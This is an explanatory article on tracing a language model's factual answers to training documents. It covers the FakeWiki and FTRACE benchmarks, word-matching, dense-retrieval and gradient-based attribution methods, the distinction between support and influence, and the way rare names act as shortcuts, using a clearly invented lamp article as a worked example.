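# Benchmarks with invented articles and anti-documents for tracing an AI model's answers to their source

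## Tracing a model's answer to a training document

Training data attribution tries to identify which parts of a language model's training text led it to write a particular output. A language model produces text by predicting one small piece after another, and nearly all the facts it can state come from the documents its developers trained it on. When a model names the author of a law or the side effect of a drug, a reader may reasonably want the source. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) called the factual version of this problem fact tracing and built FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for it (a benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known right answers). In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) introduce FakeWiki, a benchmark of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. Because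 no real document contains the invented facts, they know in advance which article each answer should be traced to.

### How a fact gets into a model

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model reads the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that actually follows. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the resulting error, the loss on a document $d$ of $T$ tokens, as

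$$L(d) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the sum; one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7. From the loss the program computes a gradient: for each of the model's internal numbers, its weights, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough sentences that give Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace, "Warsaw" becomes the probable continuation when someone asks.

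This procedure does not record which document a fact came from. Every document adjusts the same weights, and later documents adjust them again. Yu and colleagues point out that a fact like Curie's birthplace may appear in dozens of differently worded articles, alongside statements about where other people were born, so the final weights hold the sum of many small adjustments. The model answers a question by running the same next-token calculation, without looking anything up. If the user asks for a reference, it predicts the reference in the same way.

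A developer can try to train a model to identify the sources of its answers. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives every training document an identifier and trains the model to answer with both a response and the identifier of its source. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) reports that exercises linking content to identifiers raised the precision and recall of such citations by up to 32 points over more passive training. Both methods change how a model is trained, so they don't help an auditor examining a finished model that was trained the ordinary way. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training data, which determines the model's weights, from text that a system gives the model at answer time. A chatbot that searches the web before answering can list the second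 kind as its sources because it has just fetched them.

Pretraining is the first, very large round of next-token training, and continued pretraining resumes it on new text after the model is finished. For FakeWiki, Li and colleagues continued pretraining nine chat models with downloadable weights, each with between 1.1 billion and 8 billion weights, making three passes over the FakeWiki texts. These texts included the invented articles and rewritten versions of them, but not the questions and answers used in the later test. A model that then answers a question about an invented article correctly must have drawn on those texts, unless it guessed. Attribution is easier here than in real pretraining, at least in that the candidate documents are few and recent and no outside text states the same facts.

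### The task

Li and colleagues call their version of the problem pinpoint provenance. Its inputs are a question, the response that a particular language model (the target model) gave to it, and a candidate corpus, meaning the set of documents that might be the source. An attribution method is any procedure that gives each document $D_j$ in the corpus a score $\phi(r, q, D_j)$ for response $r$ to question $q$. When the documents are ranked by score, those at the top should support the response, meaning that a reader could learn the stated fact from them.

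Tracing an answer to a training document resembles ordinary search but is harder in some respects. The answer may be two words long or paraphrase the source, and the fact may appear in a subordinate clause of a long article. Tracing also requires access to the candidate corpus. Wührl and colleagues note that commercial services do not disclose their training data, which for now limits tracing mostly to developers and to researchers working with models whose training data is public.

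Li and colleagues list copyright audits, misinformation forensics, safety debugging and dataset curation as uses for tracing. In a copyright audit, a publisher wants to know whether a model's answer came from its article. In misinformation forensics, someone starts with a false claim and looks for the page the model learned it from. Safety debugging perhaps has the most concrete evidence. For *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that covers several uses of attribution, Jiao, Pan and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones. All three models they trained on the mixture gave harmful responses more often than models trained on the harmless examples alone. A developer who can find those few examples can delete them. On dataset curation, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by how useful it is for deciding what to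 train on.

These users do not all need the same thing. Wührl and colleagues observe that a blanket license can pay writers without fine-grained tracing, whereas a writer who wants a reputation as an expert needs credit for specific contributions. A statement like "grass is green" needs no source. They conclude that no single attribution system could satisfy everyone. This seems right, and it is a reason to ask which of these users a benchmark's score would help.

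The title *DataDignity* comes from an idea that Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft and one of the paper's three authors, has promoted for years. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, Lanier describes AI as a new way for people to collaborate, not a new kind of creature, because people made the data and the model finds correspondences in what they did. On this view, the people behind an output deserve to be visible. In an April 2023 *New Yorker* essay, quoted in *Microsoft is exploring a way to credit contributors to AI training data* (2025), Lanier proposed tracing "the most unique and influential contributors" whenever a large model produces something valuable. Some versions of the idea would also pay them, according to the extracts in *Jaron Lanier--There is no AI*.

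All of this depends on a technique for computing who contributed what, which UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a summary of one of Lanier's talks, calls a "provenance calculation mechanism." FakeWiki tests a much smaller piece of that. A ranked list of supporting documents does not show how much each one contributed, which a royalty would require. Li and colleagues present their system as an aid to human inspection and warn against reading a high rank as a definitive causal claim.

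### How attribution methods score a document

The simplest methods compare words. BM25, a standard formula from search engines, scores a document by the words it shares with the query. A shared word counts for more if few documents contain it, each repeat adds less than the last, and matches count for less in longer documents. In a common version of the formula, a word that occurs in $n$ of $N$ documents has the weight $\ln\left(1 + \frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$. In a corpus of 3,537 articles, a name found in a single article has a weight of about 7.8 and a word found in 1,000 of them about 1.3, so one rare name can outweigh several ordinary words.

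FakeWiki's word-matching baseline (a simple method included for comparison) is MinHash, not BM25. MinHash cuts each text into short overlapping runs of tokens and estimates the Jaccard overlap of two texts, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. To save time, it applies a series of scrambling functions to the runs, keeps the smallest value from each function, and counts how often these values match between the two texts. Unlike BM25, it gives rare words no extra weight. Unequal length also lowers the score. Counting single words for simplicity, a five-word answer and a 500-word article with no repeated words can overlap by at most 1 percent, even if the article contains the answer verbatim. MinHash is good at spotting near-copies, and Li and colleagues also use it to remove them from their corpus, but it is a weak baseline for matching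 short answers to articles.

Dense retrieval is meant to compare texts by meaning. A separate neural network, the encoder, turns each text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the query and document vectors, which is 1 when the directions coincide. Li and colleagues use several encoders from the SBERT, BGE and Contriever families, and run each once with only the model's response as the query and once with the question added. The question is often more informative than the response, since it tends to name the topic.

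BM25, MinHash and off-the-shelf dense retrieval don't examine the target model, so for the same question and response they return the same ranking whether the model trained on the documents or guessed correctly.

Other methods use the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer produces for every token as the model processes text. Akyürek and colleagues averaged these vectors into one per example and ranked training examples by cosine similarity to the query. Yu and colleagues used the final layer's vector at the last token.

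Gradient-based attribution compares the gradient of the loss on the answer with the gradient of the loss on a candidate document. If the two point the same way, a training step on that document would also have made the answer more probable, so the document gets a high score. One such method, TracIn, adds up these scores over copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Influence functions, an older family of methods, also correct for the curvature of the loss.

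Of these methods, the gradient-based ones are most directly designed to find what taught the model the fact. They also take a lot of computation, because they need a gradient for every candidate, and a full gradient has one entry for every weight. Jiao and colleagues report that the simplest variant took about three hours on one graphics processor, with an 8-billion-weight model and only 5,473 short training examples. Akyürek and colleagues avoided most of the computation by scoring only a shortlist for each query, made up of all the true sources, the top 100 results from BM25 and 200 other examples. None of the eleven baselines in FakeWiki is gradient-based.

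### Scoring a ranking

Papers on this topic repeatedly use two measures, one of which has several definitions under nearly the same name. The made-up example below has three questions, each with three correct sources in the corpus, and gives the rank a method assigns to each source.

| Question | Ranks of its correct sources | Any source in top 10? | Share of sources in top 10 | Share of sources in top 3 | 1 / best rank |
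|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6, 14 | yes | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 1, 12, 30 | yes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C | 15, 20, 41 | no | 0 | 0 | 1/15 |
| Average | | 67% | 33% | 22% | 0.52 |

The last column gives the mean reciprocal rank. For each question one takes the rank of the first correct source, inverts it, and averages over the set of questions $Q$:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

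A value of 1 means that a correct source always came first. Items ranked below the first correct source do not affect the value.

Recall@k concerns the top $k$ places. FakeWiki's formula is

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbf{1}\{\text{Top}_k(\phi_i) \cap P_i \neq \emptyset\}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of test cases, $P_i$ the set of correct sources for case $i$, and the bracketed term equals 1 if at least one correct source is among the top $k$ and 0 otherwise. In the example Recall@10 is 67 percent. Li and colleagues mainly report $k = 10$ because they imagine a human inspector with a short list to read, and for that person one good hit is enough.

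FTRACE and DATE-LM seem to define recall differently, as the share of all correct sources that appear in the top $k$, which would give 33 percent for the same rankings. Their results imply this. On FTRACE's synthetic data, TracIn had a perfect mean reciprocal rank, so a correct source always came first, yet its Recall@10 was 8.02 percent. Each query there has dozens of correct sources, too many to fit in the top ten. Under FakeWiki's rule, the score would have been 100 percent. In DATE-LM, a gradient-based method named LESS reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.991 on the largest model, with a Recall@50 of 0.491. If that recall counted queries with at least one correct source in the top 50, the mean reciprocal rank could not exceed about 0.50. Yu and colleagues use Recall@N, which sets the cutoff equal to the number of correct sources and gives 22 percent in the example.

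A Recall@10 of 50 on FakeWiki means something quite different from a Recall@10 of 50 on FTRACE, so comparing the two scores is not a sound way to rank methods. Adding correct versions of an article makes FakeWiki's test easier, because finding any one of them is enough, but it can make a high score impossible under the all-sources rule.

### An invented example

Each FakeWiki article has at most 500 words and comes with five questions. The questions have up to 20 words each, and the answers up to five words. The shorter article below follows the same pattern, but it was written for illustration and is not from any benchmark.

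> The Quennard Lamp was a fog signal in the harbor town of Ostrevik. The glassmaker Ilse Tarrobane designed it in 1874 and set a ring of green glass around the flame, so that pilots could tell it from the white lamps of the fishing boats. It burned whale oil until 1893, when the harbor board switched it to rapeseed oil after a shortage. A storm brought down the tower in 1921, and the town keeps the lens in its customs house.

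Question: Which fuel did the Quennard Lamp burn after 1893?

Answer: Rapeseed oil.

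## Documents that state a fact and documents that caused the answer

Suppose a model answers "rapeseed oil" to the question about the Quennard Lamp. The invented article supports this answer, because a reader could learn it from the third sentence. But the article may not have caused the answer. The model may have learned the fact from another text or guessed it, since rapeseed oil was a common lamp fuel in the nineteenth century. Researchers call both relations "attribution", though a method can be good at finding one and bad at finding the other.

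### Support

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, defined the two relations separately. They call support corroborative attribution. For a response $r$ to a question $q$ and a document $d$, a test of support is a function

$$v(r,d)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d \text{ corroborates } r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

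where one reads $r$ in the context of $q$. "Corroborates" can have a strict or a loose meaning. An exact match requires the words of the answer to appear in the document. A valid paraphrase requires a passage with the same meaning in other words. Textual entailment requires only that the answer follow logically from the document. The lamp article passes all three tests for "rapeseed oil." If the model had answered "a plant oil," the article would fail the exact match, and it would pass the entailment test only for a judge who knows that rapeseed is a plant.

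This definition does not mention the target model. As Worledge and colleagues point out, the same documents would support the same response from a different model. Documents that were never in any model's training data could also support it.

### Influence

Influence, or contributive attribution, compares the model with one that never saw the document. The leave-one-out definition makes this exact. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that training produces from the whole training set, and $\hat\theta_{-d}$ the weights that the same procedure produces without $d$. The influence of $d$ on $r$ is

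$$\Delta(d,r)=L(r,\hat\theta_{-d})-L(r,\hat\theta)$$

where $L(r,\theta)$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on the response $r$ to the question $q$. A positive value means that the response became less probable without the document.

The loss can change while the answer stays the same, so Worledge and colleagues also propose a version based on the answer itself. In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. A document would count as influential if removing it led the model to answer "at least 3,000 kilometers," but not if the model switched to "3,475,000 meters." Nearly all practical methods estimate the change in loss, which has a gradient.

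Computing $\Delta$ for every document would mean retraining the model once per document. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from statistics to machine learning. Instead of removing the document, they ask how the trained weights would shift if training gave it slightly more weight. The answer has a closed form:

$$\mathcal{I}(d,r)=-\nabla_\theta L(r,\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(d,\hat\theta)$$

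Here $\nabla_\theta L(r,\hat\theta)$ and $\nabla_\theta L(d,\hat\theta)$ are the gradients of the loss on the response and on the document. The symbol $\top$ turns the first gradient from a column into a row, so that the product is a single number. $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss, a square table of second derivatives that shows how each slope of the loss changes as each model weight changes, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $n$ training documents, removing $d$ amounts to changing its weight in that average by $-1/n$, so $\Delta(d,r)\approx-\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{I}(d,r)$.

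In a model with two weights, suppose the gradient on the response is $(-2,1)$, the gradient on the document is $(-1,0)$, and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. Then $\mathcal{I}=-\left(\frac{(-2)(-1)}{4}+\frac{1\cdot 0}{1}\right)=-0.5$. In a training set of 100 documents, removing this one should raise the loss on the response by about 0.005. Dividing by 4 corrects for the curvature, which Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training examples. Where the curvature is high, removing one document moves the weight little because the others hold it in place.

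The derivation assumes that the training loss is shaped like a single bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Researchers tested the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits that meets both conditions. They removed each of 500 highly influential examples in turn and retrained, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. Language models meet neither condition. Their Hessians are also enormous, with $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with 8 billion weights, so anyone who applies the formula to a language model has to approximate it heavily.

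TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, leaves the training set as it is and follows the training run. Each time the program takes a step on document $d$, the loss on $r$ goes up or down a little, and the ideal TracIn score of $d$ is the sum of those reductions. Since nobody records the loss on every future question at every step, the practical version estimates them from saved copies of the model:

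$$\text{TracIn}(d,r)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(d,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(r,\theta_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of saved copies, $\theta_i$ is the weights of the $i$-th copy, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at that stage, which sets the size of the training steps. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For the two gradients above, the product is 2, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a single step on the document should lower the loss on the response by about 0.2. Pruthi and colleagues call documents with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. On a digit classifier with 240,000 weights, the estimated and actual changes in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978 when the estimates used the weights at each step. Using only a few saved copies adds error, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research,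 points out.

The ideal TracIn scores of all training documents add up to the total fall in the loss on $r$ over the training run. Leave-one-out scores need not add up to this total, and the difference matters when two or more documents contain the same fact.

### Cases where support and influence come apart

Suppose a second article, about Ostrevik harbor, also mentions the switch to rapeseed oil, and either article alone would bring the answer's probability to 0.9. Both articles support the answer, but removing either one leaves the probability at about 0.9, so neither has any influence by the leave-one-out definition. Removing both might lower the probability to 0.01 and raise the loss from 0.1 to 4.6. Pruthi and colleagues consider leave-one-out inferior for this reason. Ideal TracIn would credit both articles, though it would probably give more credit to whichever came first in training,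 because less loss remained when the model trained on the second.

Inference causes a different difficulty. A model might learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says so, or it might infer it from "Obama was born in Honolulu," an example Akyürek and colleagues use. Whether the Honolulu sentence supports the answer depends on whether the judge may use the knowledge that Honolulu is in Hawaii. Entailment checks officially exclude outside knowledge, but Worledge and colleagues note that people and automated judges may still bring in different background knowledge. A page that places Honolulu in Hawaii could also influence the answer by supplying a fact necessary for the inference, even if it never mentions Obama. FTRACE's labels for real facts mostly cover literal statements, and Akyürek and colleagues added a synthetic set of unrelated facts partly to make such inferences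 impossible.

A model may also have learned the fact before it was trained on the document. The document still supports the answer, but training on it changed the model little. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. As a token's probability $p$ rises, its gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to $1-p$. Any benchmark that filters out facts the model already knew has to pick a cutoff, and the right one is not obvious. Akyürek and colleagues ask, for example, whether a model that produces a statement with 10 percent probability "knows" it.

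Correct guesses complicate tracing. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced the answers of an 8-billion-weight model through its entire pretraining corpus. When prompted for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa." The passage their gradient method ranked highest was about Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California. The model seems to have associated the first name with Ethiopia and guessed the city from that. A page reporting Shumye's death in Addis Ababa would support the answer even if the model had learned nothing from it.

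Finally, a document can make an answer more probable without containing the fact. When the same model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent," one of the top passages was a web page that repeatedly said an entry was only available in English and other languages. Text like this makes "English" a more probable answer to any question about languages. Finding it can help with debugging a model, but it can't serve as a citation because it doesn't state the fact.

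### How often the two coincide

Chang and colleagues measured both relations at a larger scale than anyone before them. They trained the model from scratch on the English part of C4, a web text collection of 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens, and tested it on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. Their method, TrackStar, computes the gradient of each passage, divides each entry by its typical size, and compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. It then reduces the weight of components shared by all questions of the same form and scales every vector to length one, so that long passages with large gradients do not dominate. The compressed gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

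They first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they express, and then C4 itself, where an automatic judge decided whether a passage entailed the fact. As in FakeWiki, Recall@10 counts a search as successful if at least one of the top ten passages states the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose, averaging over the top ten passages. They call this a tail-patch test. Gecko, in the table below, is a dense retrieval model.

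| Text searched | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall@10 | Tail-patch change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Labeled fact-stating sentences | | | +0.52% |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
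| C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |

BM25 had already beaten gradient methods on FTRACE's real facts. In C4, it found a passage stating the fact for 84.5 percent of the facts, compared with 51.5 percent for TrackStar. But in the tail-patch test, TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times the effect of BM25's. Sentences labeled as supporting the facts also moved the model less than TrackStar's passages did, so even a perfect search for supporting text would have found less influential sentences.

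Confidence in this result depends on the tail-patch test, which measures how training the finished model on a passage once more changes it, rather than the effect of leaving the passage out of training. A passage that taught the model the fact early in training may have little effect by then. The test also measures something close to what a gradient product estimates, so it should favor gradient methods. That advantage can't fully explain the result, because a version of the method without the scaling to length one scored only +0.04% on C4 and tended to retrieve long, irrelevant passages.

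These results also come from a model that is weak by current standards. It correctly completed 32.4 percent of the prompts in the full set of facts from which the test facts came. Across the three model sizes, from 154 million to 8 billion weights, TrackStar found more fact-stating passages with larger models and with more training. The gap may well be narrower in the models of 2026, but these experiments can't show by how much.

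In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for answers in documents that influence functions had ranked highly. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions each. Among the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01 percent, they found the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. Some of those answers were in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for matching English words would likely have missed them.

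The two percentages are hard to compare with each other or with TrackStar's. The larger model had more obscure questions, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened. The 5 million documents were a sample, so the page from which the model learned a fact may have been missing. Ruis and colleagues also chose the questions so that each model would get half of them wrong. The results for the mathematical questions are clearer. The answer appeared in the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, although many of the intermediate results occurred elsewhere in the sample. Text showing the method ranked highly instead. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 contained an explanation or a program for computing it in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. Looking for a document that states the answer is the wrong way to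 trace the source of the ability to answer questions like these.

### Gradient methods in 2026

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the text that the model generated and make two altered copies of the model. They train one copy for ten steps to make the text more probable and the other for ten steps to make it less probable. In both copies, the training keeps weights that matter a lot for the rest of the training data from changing much. They then compute the loss of every training passage under both copies and rank the passages by the size of the difference. The method relies on a hypothesis from earlier work that influence is roughly mutual, so if training on the output would change how well the model predicts a passage, the passage probably helped shape the output. This avoids computing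 a gradient for every passage each time someone traces an output.

They tested it on small models they trained on Wikipedia abstracts and on literary texts from Project Gutenberg. Their version of the tail-patch test takes one training step on the top $k$ passages together and counts a change in either direction. On Wikipedia with $k=10$, the new method's passages changed the probability of the generated text by 77.7 percent, BM25's by 57.0 percent, and TrackStar's by 8.9 percent, about the same as random passages. With only the top passage, BM25 came first, at 159.1 percent against 133.8 percent for the new method.

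This is nearly the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found for BM25 and TrackStar. But the models here were much smaller, the outputs were whole sentences instead of short answers, and TrackStar ran without the correction for questions of the same form. A small model that generates a sentence about a Wikipedia subject may reproduce much of a training passage. If it does, the passage that shares the most words with the output is probably also a cause of it. So the 2024 results don't show that word matching generally finds support but misses influence.

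Berdoz and colleagues also ran the leave-one-out comparison itself, but with groups of passages. They removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the generated text rose more when they used their own method to choose the passages than when they used BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. They tested only four generated texts, all from the literary model, so the evidence is encouraging but thin.

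In November, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) published a broader comparison, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, for which they ran 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights. They tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only between methods of the same family. Between families, only word overlap paired with dense retrieval got above 65 percent. They conclude that a method needing less compute should replace one needing more only within a family, which counts against using BM25 to shortlist documents before computing gradients. They did not test which family measures influence correctly.

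### Two other meanings of "source"

Some studies with similar titles concern neither relation. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, ask whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. For their dataset, AttriWiki, they tested whether a model could name an entity, such as a person or a town, without being given the Wikipedia passage about it. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to recall it. If it could not, they left the name in for the model to read. A simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states distinguished recalling from reading with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording accounts for some but not most of the signal. An airline could use this method to check whether its chatbot had relied on the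 official policy in its prompt. The classifier cannot identify which training document an answer came from, because its "memory" label covers all of them.

*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) uses "source" to mean the language model that wrote a text. A classifier identified which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk for 98.7 percent of passages. Accuracy fell to 53.1 percent after another model paraphrased the passages and to 29.0 percent after a rewrite in a different style, so the classifier evidently relied on wording. Knowing which model wrote a text does not identify the document behind an answer, because one model can write thousands of articles with different facts and several models can write about the same fact.

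### The relation that FakeWiki scores

In FakeWiki, a document counts as correct if it supports the answer, regardless of the target model's training. Li and colleagues say influence methods address "a complementary causal question about training dynamics."

Because the facts are invented, a correct answer that is not a lucky guess must come from the FakeWiki texts as a group. This ties stating a fact to causing the answer more closely than usual, but no single text need have caused it. The training data also included rewritten versions with the same facts, so removing one text would probably leave the answer unchanged. A flawless leave-one-out method could therefore give every correct document a score near zero and fail a benchmark that a good search engine would pass.

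Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation." A publisher whose article ranks first would know that the article contains the answer. To show that the model got the answer from the article, the publisher would need further evidence, such as results from a model retrained without the article and everything else that states the fact.

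## Word overlap and rare names as shortcuts

In a test of source tracing, a shortcut is a surface cue that leads a method to the right document without any check that the document supports the answer or influenced the model. The most common shortcut is a rare name. If a question mentions the Quennard Lamp and only one article in the corpus contains the word "Quennard," anyone can find that article with a keyword search, even without understanding the question. Li and colleagues designed FakeWiki with this problem in mind. They write that simple retrieval methods "can appear effective without demonstrating robust source attribution" when source, question and response share rare names or distinctive phrases.

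Rare names are good evidence in ordinary research. They become a problem when a test has too few cases where the name points to one document and the answer is in another. The score then can't distinguish a method that follows the name from one that follows the answer.

### How one name decides a ranking

Akyürek and colleagues used the following version of BM25 to score a document $d$ for a query $q$:

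$$\text{BM25}(d,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(\frac{N+1}{N_t}\right)\left(\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(d,t)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L(d)}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+f(d,t)}+1\right)$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query. $N$ is the number of documents, $N_t$ the number that contain $t$, and $f(d,t)$ the number of times $t$ occurs in $d$. $L(d)$ is the length of the document and $L_{\text{avg}}$ the average length. $k_1$ limits how much repeating a word can raise the score, and $b$ controls how much the score drops for long documents. Common values are $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$. The formula as written applies the final $+1$ to every document for every query word, so the $+1$ does not affect the order of the documents, and the example below leaves it out.

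In a hypothetical corpus of 3,537 articles, three contain "Quennard." One is the encyclopedia entry on the lamp. Another is a biography of a botanist, Odile Quennard, which contains the surname four times and never mentions the lamp. The third is a harbor history that gives the relevant fact in other words: "By 1894 the Quennard light ran on colza." (Colza is another name for rapeseed oil.) The query combines the question with the model's answer: "Which fuel did the Quennard Lamp burn after 1893? Rapeseed oil." In this corpus, "lamp" occurs in 50 articles, "1893" in 60, "rapeseed" in 5, "oil" in 200 and "after" in 1,500. The three articles that contain "Quennard" are of average length.

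| Article | Gives the fuel? | Query words in it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry on the lamp | yes | Quennard, lamp, 1893, rapeseed, oil (twice), after | 26.9 |
| Biography of Odile Quennard | no | Quennard (four times) | 12.9 |
| Harbor history | yes | Quennard | 7.1 |

The name has a weight of $\ln(3538/3)\approx 7.07$, and four occurrences multiply that weight by 1.82. This alone ranks the biography well above the harbor history, although only the harbor history contains the answer.

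The top result is also somewhat suspect. A benchmark would record a success for the right answer, but BM25 would have ranked the entry on the lamp first for almost any answer. If the model had wrongly answered "kerosene," the entry would have lost the points for "rapeseed" and "oil" but still scored 16.3, ahead of the other two.

### FTRACE's real facts

The first large test of fact tracing ran into this problem in 2022. Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE-TREx, the part of FTRACE with real facts, from two existing collections. TREx contains sentences from the summaries at the top of Wikipedia articles, each labeled with the facts it expresses. LAMA contains a template sentence for each of many such facts, for example "Kenneth Leighton plays piano." In both collections, the researchers blanked out either the subject or the object for a model to fill in. About 1.56 million blanked TREx sentences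 were the possible sources, and 31,479 LAMA sentences were the queries. A TREx sentence was a correct source if it was labeled with the query's fact. A query had 83 correct sources on average, counting different blanks in the same sentence separately.

Akyürek and colleagues tested mT5-base, a Google model with 580 million weights. Its pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so it had already seen many of the facts. Before further training, the right answer was among its top three predictions for 24.3 percent of the queries. Fine-tuning on the TREx examples (further training on a narrower set of data) raised accuracy to 47.4 percent. To test only facts that the fine-tuning had taught, they kept the queries whose right answer was outside the top three before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards.

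For each query, the methods ranked a shortlist with four parts:

- all the correct sources;
- the top 100 results from BM25, as distractors with similar wording;
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, because the neural methods tended to pick any example with the right answer;
- 100 examples chosen at random.

This design favors the neural methods, which faced a few hundred distractors instead of more than a million. It did not help BM25, because the shortlist already contained everything BM25 would have ranked near the top.

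The table gives averages over three random draws of 200 queries, multiplied by 100. The "before" column uses copies of the model saved during pretraining, and the "after" column uses the fine-tuned model.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank, before | Mean reciprocal rank, after | Best Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.55 | 77.55 | 60.89 |
| TracIn (gradients) | 62.38 | 48.56 | 57.54 |
| Hidden states | 60.59 | 64.29 | 57.89 |
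| TracIn and hidden states combined | 67.66 | 58.52 | 61.72 |
| Any example with the same answer | 14.50 | 14.50 | 10.32 |

Akyürek and colleagues ran BM25 with its default settings and tuned the neural methods extensively, yet the best combination still trailed BM25 by about ten points in mean reciprocal rank. BM25's advantage was mostly in ranking a correct sentence first, but the combined method found a slightly larger share of the correct sources in the top ten.

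The sample retrievals show what the methods matched. For "Kenneth Leighton plays ___," TracIn's top three results were sentences about Leighton Park School, a priest named Kenneth Augustine Bray, and a church on Leighton Road. The hidden-state method ranked the artist Clara Leighton and the film actress Lillian Leighton above the composer. So the neural methods also matched names, but less accurately than BM25. BM25 made similar mistakes. For "Mishal Husain works for ___," its third result was a sentence about someone else that began "He now works for the BBC."

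The labels may also have helped BM25. All three of its results for Kenneth Leighton were versions of one sentence, which says that the composer wrote a prize-winning piece for piano. The benchmark counts this sentence as a correct source for the claim that Leighton plays the piano, though a careful reader would not. BM25 ranks text by matching words, and the sentence contains both "Kenneth Leighton" and "piano." Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are semi-automatic and may contain errors. If many labels count a sentence as a source only because two names appear in it together, the benchmark partly defines a source by word overlap. The paper prints too few examples to show how common this is.

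### Why the embedding layer matters

A language model's first layer, the embedding layer, is a lookup table with one vector for each token, so "Leighton" gets the same vector in a sentence about a composer as in one about a school. Later layers adjust the vectors to the context. Akyürek and colleagues tested both neural methods on various layers and combinations of layers, and both worked best with the embedding layer alone.

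For the hidden-state method, this means averaging vectors that don't yet reflect context. The average depends on which words a text contains but not on their order. Two texts are rated similar if they share words or if their words have similar vectors, as "composer" and "musician" might. This is a looser form of word matching than BM25, and it doesn't explicitly give rare words more weight. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the method's effectiveness comes from similarity of vocabulary.

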